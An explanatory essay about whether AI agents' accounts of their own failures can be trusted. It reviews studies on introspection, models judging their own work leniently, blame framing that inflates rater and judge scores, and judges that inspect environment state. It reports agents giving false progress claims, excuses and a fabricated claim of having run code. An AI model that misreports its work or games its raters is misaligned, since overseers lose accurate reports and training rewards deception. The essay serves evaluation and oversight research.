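A developer who can't rerun the refund can still ask the agent why it paid the wrong amount. Suppose the agent replies that it saw both policies and thought the new one applied only to orders placed after March. The log shows which file the agent opened, but not what it thought the other file was for. If the reply is true, the developer should make the new policy's start date clearer, which would have been hard to work out from the log. The best reason to keep the agent's account is that it may reveal a misunderstanding or intention that left no other record.

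The reply may also be a plausible story that the agent composed afterwards. A language model writes explanations as it writes everything else, by producing text that fits what came before. Another model with the same transcript could write an equally convincing explanation, and neither has to be true. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) suggests that standard training rewards models for accurate statements about the world but not about themselves, which is one reason to expect mistakes.

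*Would this change your answer?* describes a test in which Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write about them. With the list in its original order, the model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning described the show as a big hit. When the researchers moved the show, the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when it came first and in 4 of 30 when it came last. The show may well have been a hit, but its position in the list, which was absent from the reasoning, mattered more.

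### What the agent has that other readers lack

An agent explains itself mostly from the transcript, which anyone else can read. It may also have some reasoning that the scaffold didn't save. The same model made the decisions and writes the explanation, so whatever made it rely on the old policy is still in its parameters. Some sign of this may also appear in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. But the model may not be able to describe any of this.

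Outside observers have had difficulty identifying the causes of a model's behaviour from its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether an edit to a prompt would change the behaviour of another model, Gemma 3. From the transcript alone, it scored an AUROC of 0.814. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Claude did no better with three tools for interpreting Gemma's activations, scoring between 0.808 and 0.812.

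One of those tools describes activations in ordinary language. The researchers checked its output for 479 prompt edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, and the output stated the causal link in only three cases. It usually described both the edited text and the behaviour, but the predictor had to guess whether one caused the other. This doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because the link may be somewhere in the model's parameters, or the tools may be too crude to find it.

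### A test for self-knowledge

If an agent knows something about its failure that outsiders don't, its explanation should predict replay results better than an explanation from an outside model with the same trace. An evaluator could test this as follows:

1. Before any replay, collect one explanation from the agent and one from an outside model that has read the trace.
2. Choose several changes to the run, such as opening the current policy or removing the timeout.
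3. Ask a separate model to predict which changes will turn the failure into a success. It predicts once from the trace alone, once with the agent's explanation and once with the outside model's.
4. Run the changed continuations and the placebo replays, and score the predictions.

The result is a difference between two accuracies:

self-advantage = accuracy with the agent's explanation − accuracy with the outside model's explanation

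The outside model should be at least as capable as the agent. Otherwise, the agent could win just by being a better reader.

In the refund case, the agent would do worse than an outside model that named the old policy as the cause, because correcting the policy usually fixed the refund in the replays and removing the timeout didn't. One failure is little evidence about agents in general, so the evaluator would need to repeat the comparison over many runs.

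The closest experiments so far test whether explanations help to predict how a model answers a slightly different question. The most favourable result comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which tested 18 models on seven sets of data. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a patient who differed in one or two details. The researchers measured how much the explanation reduced the second model's errors:

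share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Explanations removed 11% to 37% of prediction errors, depending on the model that wrote them. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed more of the errors, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time without an explanation, that is roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred.

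The outside models in this comparison were explaining their own answers, which happened to match the first model's. They might have done better if they had been trying to explain why the first model answered as it did, so the first model's small advantage might shrink further in a test that asked them to do that.

The same study found that 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and said that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An agent could likewise excuse a failure by citing a general rule that it doesn't follow in the next case.

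*Would this change your answer?* found that models' ordinary explanations of their behaviour didn't help other models predict how editing a prompt would change that behaviour. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in responses to mostly everyday chat prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`. They then asked five other models to predict the effects of such edits, with and without the first model's explanation.

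An agent's failed task is probably more like these unexpected mistakes than like classifying patients from a short list of features. The second result is therefore the better guide to agents, although only about 9% of the prompts came from agent transcripts.

### Does the written reasoning drive the outcome?

One way to test the reasoning an agent writes along the way is to change it and see what happens. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, took the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o, replaced the first step with its opposite and let the agent continue. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a* on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for each test is

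φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

A score near zero means that reversing the first step made almost no difference to the answer.

| Type of question | Mean φ | Share of answers that barely changed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one test, the altered first reasoning step said that humans do not cause climate change, but the agent gave almost the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions, the answer comes from information already stored in the model, and the reasoning is an after-the-fact justification.

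In the experiment, an unchanged answer doesn't establish that the agent ignored its reasoning, because the agent may have noticed the false step and corrected it later. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often did notice the false step. In those runs, the later reasoning may have kept the answer right.

The paper describes a set of 500 questions but bases its overall rate of 76.7% on 30 reasoning traces. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 92% needs at least 12 traces and one that rounds to 96% needs at least 23. The study also used only one agent and altered only the first step.

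The method would be more informative on a task like the refund, where the model can't recall the right amount from its training. An evaluator could change "this policy is current" to "this policy is out of date" in the agent's reasoning at step 4. If the agent didn't notice the change and still paid the old rate, its stated belief about the policy probably didn't lead to the payment.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, using the model's own probabilities to explain what an agent did even when nothing had visibly gone wrong. In its example, a customer asks for news of a delayed parcel and the agent immediately issues a refund, because its memory contains good ratings for earlier refunds. A checker might count this as a success, and methods that look for errors would find none.

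Their method shows the model its history one step at a time and measures how likely the final action becomes after each step:

gain of a step = ln(probability of the action with this step included) − ln(probability before it)

Suppose the refund model assigns the wrong payment a probability of 1% before the old policy enters its history and 40% afterwards. The policy's gain is ln(0.40 ÷ 0.01), or about 3.7. If the timeout then raises the probability from 40% to 42%, its gain is only 0.05. The method then removes one sentence at a time from the highest-scoring steps and measures how far the action's probability falls. It also measures how likely the action is when the model sees each sentence without the rest of the history.

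Qian and colleagues tried this on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial adviser instructed to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had saved money and brought in extra income. That is a sensible answer, but the researchers had designed the scenarios around such influences, so these cases provide little evidence of how the method would handle a long and messy run.

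The calculation also doesn't rerun the task. It scores the payment as if the payment came right after each step, so it could miss a timeout that mattered because it changed what the agent did next. The calculation could still be a useful check on an explanation because it depends on the model's probabilities, not on what the agent says about itself.

### How models judge work they have just done

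An agent might have some self-knowledge and still give a biased account. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge their own work too leniently. They asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. The models rated an action in the same reply that produced it, in answer to a follow-up question, or, for comparison, in a new conversation where the user presented the same action.

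Models tended to rate their actions higher when these appeared in their own earlier output. GPT-5 separated its working patches from its broken ones very well in a new conversation, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when it answered a follow-up question and to 0.89 when it rated a patch in the reply that produced it. The ratings rose mostly for broken patches.

Some of the shifts were large. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code that they had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in the project. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason longer did not consistently help.

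The effect depended on whether the model had produced the work itself. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in a format that made them look like its own, it still scored 0.99. Telling a model who had written a patch usually made a difference of less than half a point out of ten. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from another model could therefore miss the problem.

These findings cast doubt on the usual practice of asking an agent "why did this fail?" in the same conversation, where models rate their own work most leniently. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, not explanations of causes, and used short tasks. But an agent that underrates its own mistake seems more likely to attribute the failure to something else, such as a timeout. A simple precaution is to give the transcript to the same model in a new conversation and ask there, although the model then can't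 draw on any reasoning missing from the transcript.

### Why a questionnaire isn't enough

People often credit their own ability when they succeed and blame circumstances when they fail, which psychologists call self-serving bias. The obvious way to test a model for it is to adapt a psychological test. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests of this general kind for 30 biases and ran them on 20 models. Each test puts the model in the role of a manager and asks it for a decision twice, with one detail changed.

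For example, one version asks a marketing manager what share of a budget to spend on a promotion. The other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. If the model names a different share in the second version, the irrelevant number may have influenced it. A similar test of self-serving bias might describe a project that succeeded in one version and failed in the other, then ask the model how much the manager's own decisions contributed.

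The model answering the questionnaire hasn't managed anything, so there is no log to compare with its answer and no true division of credit that the answer could get wrong. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this limitation matters a great deal, since models barely reacted to being told they had written some code but did react to code they had just produced. A model could therefore pass the questionnaire and still make excuses for its own work.

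A better test would give an agent real tasks with known causes of failure. In some runs the researcher would plant a fault in a tool, and in others the agent would fail through its own mistake, confirmed by replay. An agent with a self-serving bias would blame tools for its own mistakes more often than it blamed itself for faulty tools, while an agent that is merely bad at diagnosis would make both errors at similar rates.

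### Training models to explain themselves

If models' explanations are unreliable because nobody trained them to be accurate, training might improve them. *Would this change your answer?* tried this training, using the results of its prompt edits. The researchers showed a model its own response and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change its behaviour. They knew the right answer because they had already run each edit. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

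The skill carried over to situations the training didn't cover. In one of these, a user asked whether someone had behaved badly and gave their own opinion, and the model had to say whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterwards, it said yes in 82% of the cases where its answer did depend on the opinion and in 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model improved much less on this task, recognising the influence in 11% of cases, up from none.

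On new examples of odd behaviour, both trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the transcript. That is an improvement, but it doesn't show self-knowledge, especially since two models in the same study predicted each other as accurately as they predicted themselves.

The researchers also trained models to write full explanations in their own words, which is closer to what a developer wants from an agent, but this worked less well. When asked to explain an answer, the larger model correctly judged the influence of a planted hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the smaller one didn't improve. On the odd behaviours, the new explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations sounded confident and specific but were often wrong. An agent trained this way might give the refund developer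 a more convincing wrong answer.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reports a much more encouraging result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about the model's behavior in its usual role as the assistant. The assistant never sees these answers. The training questions were about what the assistant would do next, or why it had replied in a certain way after the researchers gave it a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked, but the observer reported that no code had run.

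The researchers then tested several methods on new questions, such as whether the assistant had lied, cheated on a coding task or changed its answer to please the user. These are the average scores when each method answered immediately, without reasoning first:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The assistant, after similar training but without a separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general honesty training | 0.864 |
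| An outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A tool that reads the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, when asked directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers take the gap between the observer and the two trained outside models as evidence that a model has useful access to itself. But the ordinary outside model scored 0.828 without this training, so the two trained ones may have been poor at the task. And when the methods could reason before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and the outside model 0.822. The researchers think the observer's lower score may come mostly from the answer format, since each method then had to state a single probability.

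The paper tested only one model, and only on questions with simple answers. It didn't check explanations the observer gave in its own words. Most of the questions were about what the assistant had done, so a good score doesn't mean the observer could explain why a refund went wrong. Unexpectedly, the ordinary assistant also became more reliable. Its score when asked directly rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and the researchers don't know why.

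OpenAI's work on confessions (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) has the narrower aim of training the assistant to admit its own misbehaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* argues that such methods teach one kind of report about a limited range of behaviour, and can't correct a model that is sincerely wrong about what it did. A confession could help if the refund agent knew that it had skipped a check, but would help less if the agent believed that the timeout was to blame. Khullar and colleagues also point out that a confession requires a model to report on its own earlier output, which is the setting where they found the most leniency, so the training would have to overcome that bias.

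Better explanations could also stop being reliable once developers reward them. The researchers who built the observer advise against using its reports to train the assistant, because the assistant might learn to behave in ways the observer doesn't detect.

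## How assigning blame or credit changes a rater's score

Rewarding an agent's explanations also rewards whatever wording raters like. Suppose two copies of the refund agent take the same 14 steps and pay the same wrong amount. In their final messages, one writes that the order system timed out, and the other writes that it relied on an old policy. If raters consistently score the first copy higher, the reason must be where the message places the blame, because nothing else differs. Researchers have mostly made such comparisons by having people judge robots, voice assistants or companies after something went wrong.

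### When a machine blames its user

In Groom, Chen and colleagues' *Critic, compatriot, or chump?* (2010), people taught a robot their personal preferences. The robot did badly, then blamed the person, the team or itself. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them, and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two. Kaniarasu and Steinfeld's *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction* (2014) compared the same three targets of blame and found that the choice affected trust.

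A later experiment, *I think you are doing a bad job!* (Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021), tested whether it matters if the blame is deserved. Sixty students played a counting game with a humanoid robot called Pepper. Every team learned that it had come sixth. The screen also showed individual scores, in which the robot did worse than the student for half of the students and better for the other half. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job", so it sometimes blamed the player who had done better.

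Students found the robot friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and were more willing to work with it again. The target of the blame accounted for about 26% of the variation in friendliness ratings, 14% in trustworthiness and 11% in willingness. Whether the blame was correct had no significant effect on any rating, even though the students could see the scores. They seemed to find the robot friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, but with only 15 students in each group, this may be due to chance.

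Blame had less influence on what the students thought of the robot's ability. Their ratings of its reliability did not differ significantly. In a second round, when the robot contradicted their answers, the students gave in somewhat more often to the robot that had blamed itself, but this difference was not significant either.

*It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation* (Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp) reports a similar pattern among 36 people who played a puzzle game with a virtual agent called Sam. On a five-point scale, Sam's trustworthiness averaged 3.81 when it blamed itself and 2.55 when it blamed the player. Its competence averaged 3.12 and 2.90, a difference that chance could easily explain. When Sam blamed itself, it also apologized and gave an excuse (it had caught a virus), which may have contributed to the higher trustworthiness rating. Sam blamed either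 itself or the player in every version, so the experiment can't show whether accepting blame raised the rating or blaming the player lowered it.

A rater who answers a narrow question, such as whether the customer got the right amount, may therefore be harder to sway than one who gives a general score for quality. When users score their own agents, an agent that blames an unclear request is blaming the person who will score it, and on this evidence it may lose marks even when its explanation is correct.

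### When a machine blames something else

An agent can often blame a tool or a server instead of the user. *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier driving-simulator study in which drivers rated the car higher when its voice system blamed the road instead of the driver. The paper's own experiment compared blaming a third party with accepting blame.

In that experiment, 37 people did simulated online shopping with five voice assistants. Each assistant confused two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and got it right on the second try. One assistant did not apologise. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either admitted confusing the words or blamed a system update by the engineering team.

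Among the assistants that apologised seriously, the one that accepted blame scored 4.22 out of 5 for intelligence and 4.26 for likeability, while the one that blamed the engineers scored 3.61 and 3.60. Blaming the engineers was sometimes worse than not apologising at all. Participants rated their willingness to use the assistant again at 3.24 when it apologised seriously but blamed the engineers, and at 3.81 when it did not apologise.

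Accepting blame can make a machine seem more able as well as more pleasant, but participants may have been rewarding a convincing explanation, whoever it blamed. The assistants that accepted blame also gave the true cause, and participants could see that the word had two meanings.

Whether accepting blame restores more trust can depend on how human the agent seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), 193 people made 40 investment choices with advice from an AI agent that at some point let them down. Trust in a human-like agent recovered better if it blamed itself, while trust in a machine-like agent recovered better if it named an outside cause. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the human-like agent had a picture of a person and called itself "I", while the machine-like one had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. A coding agent that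 writes "I" in a terminal window has features of both, so it is hard to say which result applies to it.

Zhang (2021) compared both kinds of apology with a denial and with no response, in 743 observations. Theories about where people locate the cause of a failure explained only part of the differences in trust. The type of failure and the type of response also had separate effects.

People may also prefer a response simply because it contains an explanation. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. The correction was always the same, but the apology could be a bare "I'm sorry", an expression of sympathy or an account of how the mistake came about. Participants generally preferred the account of the cause, but they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had shown gender bias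 and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference. They saw only the conversation, so they might have liked a false account of the cause just as much.

Raters may not be neutral even when the agent offers no explanation. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They judged the AI to be more of a cause than the user, more to blame, and better able to foresee the result (average foreseeability ratings were 67.9 for the AI and 38.1 for the user). Because the AI chose to commit a crime, this finding is weak evidence about ordinary failures. It does suggest that raters assign some agents most of the blame before reading any explanation, leaving more blame for an excuse to reduce.

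The participants who judged robots and assistants in these experiments already knew that something had gone wrong, and only had to decide what they thought of the machine. A rater scoring an agent's run often has to work out whether the task failed at all. If the refund agent says "I relied on an old policy," people might like it more, but the rater also learns that the refund is probably wrong, and could fail the run.

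### How analysts and investors judge excuses

A financial analyst's job resembles a rater's because analysts put a number on a company's performance after seeing both its results and its managers' explanation. *To blame or not to blame* (Barton and Mercer, 2005) tested 124 analysts. A plausible claim that a temporary outside event had caused poor results led them to forecast higher earnings and value the company's shares more highly than no explanation did. An implausible claim led them to forecast lower earnings than no explanation did.

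*Explaining poor financial performance to analysts* (Drake, 2004) describes an earlier version of the study with 94 analysts. All saw the same bad results. One group got no explanation, and managers told the other two that an earthquake in Turkey was responsible. For one of these groups the epicentre was next to the company's stores, and for the other it was far away. According to Mercer, the bad excuse backfired because analysts took it as a sign that the truth must be worse.

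This study comes closest to testing attribution framing with the results held fixed, and its findings count against relying on a fact check. The refund agent's timeout is like the earthquake near the stores. A rater who looks for the timeout will find it in the log, and may become more lenient after confirming it.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why CEOs need to show more humility when results are poor* (2023) summarises a study of more than 35,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss their latest results with analysts. Analysts gave higher earnings forecasts when chief executives attributed poor results to causes inside the company, but not when executives were modest about good results. An online experiment with 307 analysts replicated these findings.

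The calls don't isolate the effect of the wording, because the companies differed in other ways. The researchers measured attribution by counting words such as "I" and "our" on one side and "competition" and "industry" on the other. They think chief executives who accept responsibility tend to be better at the job, so the analysts' higher forecasts were correct rather than biased. If so, the wording was useful evidence about the speaker, but it would stop being useful if every chief executive learned to use it.

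*Poor performance and the value of corporate honesty* (Chance, Cicon and Ferris, 2015) has the same difficulty. It compared companies that publicly blamed themselves for poor results with companies that blamed outside causes. Both groups had been doing badly for reasons specific to the company, which suggests the outside causes were often excuses. Afterwards, the companies that blamed themselves improved and the others stayed weak. CFA Institute (2016) lists profit margins and earnings growth among the measures that improved. But the companies that accepted blame also gave more detail about what had gone wrong. They may have recovered because they had found the problem, and admitting it may have made little difference.

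According to the Holmes Report's *Companies that accept responsibility outperform those that deflect blame*, slightly more than two-thirds of the study's 150 announcements blamed outside forces. Carrier Management (2015) reports that 44% of those companies replaced their chief executive within a year, compared with 32% of the companies that accepted responsibility. If the announcements split about 100 to 50, the 12-point gap could easily be due to chance.

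Other evidence suggests excuses protect executives, at least for a while. In *The Blame Game*, Zhou (2014) measured how much executives blamed the economy or their industry in earnings calls. More blaming predicted lower share returns after the call, even allowing for the general tone of the discussion. Investors seem to have been slow to see through the excuses, since otherwise the price would have fallen straight away and later returns would have been normal. A later version of the work, *Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions*, found that blaming also weakened the link between executives' performance and whether they lost their jobs.

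Investors can eventually correct a mistake about a company because it publishes new results every quarter. A rater usually scores a run once, soon after it ends, and training uses that score, so an excuse that persuades the rater for only a few minutes may still affect training.

### What a favourable framing is worth

Model judges can be influenced in a similar way. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that in 800 runs of web tasks, false accounts of progress or of outside obstacles raised judges' false-pass rates, even though the agents' actions and observations were unchanged. This effect is separate from models' leniency towards their own earlier output, because the judge is scoring another agent's work.

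A short calculation gives the size of the incentive. Suppose a run earns a reward of 1 if the rater passes it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the agent's true success rate. Then

expected reward = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-pass rate

If a hypothetical agent succeeds 40% of the time, and its rater has a recall of 0.85 and a false-pass rate of 0.15, the agent's expected reward is 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.43. If a certain way of describing failures raises the false-pass rate by 0.08, to 0.23, the expected reward rises to 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.23 = 0.478, although the agent's work is no better.

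To earn the same increase honestly, the agent would have to succeed more often. Each extra point of true success is worth only 0.70 points of reward, because the rater would have passed some of those runs anyway and still fails some successes. So

equivalent improvement = (1 − p) × rise in false-pass rate ÷ (recall − false-pass rate)

which gives 0.6 × 0.08 ÷ 0.70, or about 7 points. That is a lot to get from wording.

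By contrast, credit-claiming wording affects the score through recall, because it makes the rater less likely to mark a successful run as failed. The table compares the two types of wording, with the same rater and a rise of 0.08 in each case.

| True success rate | Blame framing that raises the false-pass rate is worth | Credit framing that raises recall is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.3 points of real improvement | 1.1 points |
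| 40% | 6.9 points | 4.6 points |
| 70% | 3.4 points | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 1.1 points | 10.3 points |

Excuses raise scores most for agents that usually fail, and claims of credit raise them most for agents that usually succeed. Both effects are larger when the rater is less accurate. If the rater had a recall of 0.70 and a false-pass rate of 0.30, the same excuse would add 12 points to the score of the agent that succeeds 40% of the time.

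Excuses can also hurt the agent. If it mentions timeouts in every final message, a rater may begin to doubt runs that went well. At a 40% success rate, the framing would still benefit the agent overall unless it lowered recall by more than 12 points. An agent that made excuses only when it had failed would avoid this problem.

### How training can select an excuse

All of this can happen even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer trains the agent in rounds. In each round, the agent attempts many tasks, the rater passes some of the runs, and the developer trains the agent to imitate those. At the start, 10% of runs happen to contain the favourable framing, and they are no better or worse than the rest.

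Runs with the framing pass 47.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for runs without it. Because the model imitates the runs that pass, the odds of the framing appearing grow by a factor of 0.478 ÷ 0.430, or about 1.11, in every round. If the model imitated those runs perfectly and nothing else changed, the framing would appear in 24% of runs after 10 rounds, 48% after 20 and 73% after 30.

Real training is more complicated, and other pressures may have the opposite effect. But this can happen even if the model has no beliefs about the rater.

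The same process could teach an agent to accept blame it doesn't deserve. The students who played with Pepper liked self-blame whether or not it was correct. If raters reward humility, an agent may learn to write "I should have checked more carefully" even when a server outage caused the failure, and a developer who believes it won't fix the server.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains an agent on raters' scores and then measures whether it shifts blame more often, so the idea that such training produces blame-shifting remains a prediction. The closest case is Qwen-AgentWorld, but it wasn't explaining its own failures.

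A researcher could first measure the effect on raters by taking finished runs, writing two truthful versions of the final message for each that place the blame differently, and randomly assigning raters to see one version or the other. Reliably detecting a rise in the false-pass rate from 15% to 23% would take about 370 ratings of failed runs for each version. The robot and voice-assistant experiments, with 36 to 60 participants, were far too small to detect an effect of that size on pass rates.

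The second part would be to train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with scores from a rater who reads the final message and the other with a checker's scores. Both copies would then take the test for self-serving bias proposed earlier, in which the researcher already knows the cause of each failure. If training on the rater's scores causes blame-shifting, the first copy should blame tools for its own mistakes more often than the second.

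The result is hard to predict because training should also make the agent better at the tasks. It would then have fewer failures to excuse and gain less from excuses. Any effect would be easiest to see on tasks that stay hard throughout training.

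## Withholding the agent's account from raters

A developer who worries about excuses can withhold the agent's final message from raters without waiting for that experiment. If no rater reads the message from the refund run, the agent can't raise its score by blaming the timeout. Two runs with the same actions and result get the same score, whatever the agent wrote about them.

The best argument for withholding the agent's account is that the developer doesn't need to know which wording works on a judge. *Gaming the Judge* tested five ways of rewriting an agent's reasoning, and the researchers warn that agents may find others, such as an odd trigger word that happens to sway one judge. Withholding the text protects a judge from all of them, including new ones that it might not resist even if trained on the known five. It also protects the judge from true excuses that pass a fact check, like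 the timeout. In the earlier reward calculation, wording the judge never sees changes neither recall nor the false-pass rate, so it adds nothing to the agent's reward.

### What the rater sees

Designs differ in how much of the agent's text they remove. In the table, each row adds something to the row above it.

| The rater sees | What this adds in the refund case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final state only | The shop's accounts and files, including the amount paid | Misses misconduct that left no mark, such as reading a customer's private file |
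| Actions and tool outputs | Which policy the agent opened, the timeout and the retry | Some actions make little sense without the reasoning behind them |
| Everything except the final message | The agent's reasoning at each step | The reasoning may contain the same excuse |
| Everything | The final message | Any wording can affect the score |

The rater also needs the user's request and whatever defines success, which here is the current policy. The simplest rater of final states is a checker that compares the amount paid with the correct amount. That is enough for the refund, unless the shop also wants to know whether the agent looked at other customers' orders.

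Hiding an agent's identity from raters is a different precaution from withholding its account. In *CoArena*, Kovuru and Jannu (2026) describe an arena where a user submits a task and two agents attempt it at the same time on identical virtual desktops. A judge, who may be the user, then compares the runs. The server withholds the agents' names until the judge has picked one, declared a tie, rejected both or abstained. But the judge can replay every step, open the delivered files and read both final messages.

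Hiding agents' names stops judges from favouring a famous company's agent, but they can still favour the agent with the more persuasive message. The arena converts votes into Elo ratings. A message style that won 55% of the votes against an equally good rival would add 400 × log₁₀(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 35 points. In the paper's invented leaderboard of five agents, adjacent agents are only 51 to 90 points apart. The arena uses three judges instead of one for a random sample of runs, but that wouldn't reveal this bias if all three liked the same style.

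Kovuru and Jannu report no measurements from a deployed system, so it is unclear how much the messages would affect votes. They also have a good reason to show raters the messages, because some of their example tasks ask the agent to report a fare or summarise two shops' return policies. Their plan for turning failed runs into training tasks uses stricter scoring. In the fare example, the grader requires a nonstop flight in the final state and no payment step in the trajectory, so a run that ends on a flight with a stop fails however persuasive the agent's message is.

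### Telling the rater to ignore the account

A simpler option is to leave the account in and warn the judge not to trust it. *Gaming the Judge* tested such a warning by instructing judges to rely on the user's goal, the agent's actions and the screenshots. The table shows how far false claims of progress raised each judge's false-pass rate, with and without the warning.

| Judge | Rise without the warning | Rise with the warning |
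|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |

The warning helped all four judges but didn't fully protect any of them. Newer judges may follow such a warning better. Still, a judge has to read the agent's account before discounting it, and by then the account may have changed how the judge interprets the evidence. In one run, an agent clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March, and the rewritten reasoning claimed that the system had confirmed the right date. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its verdict from failure to success, although the wrong click was in the record.

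Asking the same judge many times and taking the majority verdict also helped only partly. With up to 32 judgments per run, the rise in false passes shrank by 8 to 12 points for GPT-4o and Pixtral-12B. Both still passed many failed runs because they kept making the same mistake, which a majority vote does not correct.

A developer can also confirm that the agent's account was removed by checking the judge's input. If the judge is instead instructed to ignore the account, the input doesn't show whether it did.

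### A judge that inspects the result

The most direct test of a judge that never sees the agent's account is the study that Setia and colleagues published in November 2026. Their judges mainly looked for harm, such as stolen files or damaged browser data. A language model judged each run under three conditions:

- Trajectory only: the judge reads the request, the agent's tool calls and the final message, then answers in one go.
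- State only: the judge can look around the environment with tools that can't change anything. It works out what would be true there if the agent had caused harm, and checks.
- Both: the judge has the tools and the trajectory.

The judging model, the definition of harm and the reasoning effort were the same in all three.

One module enforces the withholding. It contains a table of what each judge may see, and it replaces the trajectory and the agent's messages with empty values before any other code assembles the evidence. Setia and colleagues put this in a single place because forgetting to remove the trajectory wouldn't cause an error. The state-only judge would become a copy of the judge that sees both the state and the trajectory, and the results would still look plausible.

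An invented example in the paper shows what a state-only judge can add. A user asks an agent to email a slide deck to a group, and the agent does so. The trajectory looks routine, but the group's membership list, visible only in the environment, includes an outside address.

The researchers used three collections of runs. In two of them, built on the DecodingTrust tests, agents worked with files or a browser, and a separate program confirmed which attacks had done harm. The third, OS-Harm, has 150 runs in which agents operated a computer. People had labelled each run safe or unsafe.

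| Judge | Harms caught, files (44) | Harms caught, browser (22) | Harms caught, OS-Harm (61) | False alarms, OS-Harm (86 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 68% | 23% | 67% | 6 |
| State only | 89% | 95% | 64% | 14 |
| Both, in one judge | 91% | 91% | 69% | 14 |
| An alarm from either the trajectory-only or the state-only judge | 93% | 95% | 77% | 15 |

The gap is largest in the browser, probably because it's often harder to tell what a click does than what a typed command does. But the trajectory-only judge had no tools, so its weaker results don't show that the agent's account misled it, since it may just have had less evidence.

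The trajectory-only and state-only judges missed different harms. Of the 127 harms, both judges caught 66, the state-only judge alone caught 33, the trajectory-only judge alone caught 10, and neither caught 18. In eight of those 10, the agent had obeyed a harmful instruction but left the environment unchanged. In another case, an agent deleted a file, and the state-only judge couldn't tell that the file had ever existed. A rater who sees only the final state therefore also needs a copy of the starting state.

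Comparing the state-only judge with the judge that saw both the state and the trajectory is a better test of withholding, because both judges had tools. According to the paper's abstract, the judge that saw both missed more harms. That was true in the browser, but the paper's counts for all three collections show that it caught 102 of the 127 harms, compared with 99 for the state-only judge. Hiding the trajectory from a judge that could inspect the environment therefore made little difference to how many harms it caught.

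The judge did much less checking of its own when it had the agent's trajectory. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, the state-only judge averaged 18.5 tool calls to gather evidence, and the judge with the trajectory averaged 7.4. In one browser case, the state-only judge found the harm, but the same model cleared the agent when it also had the trajectory.

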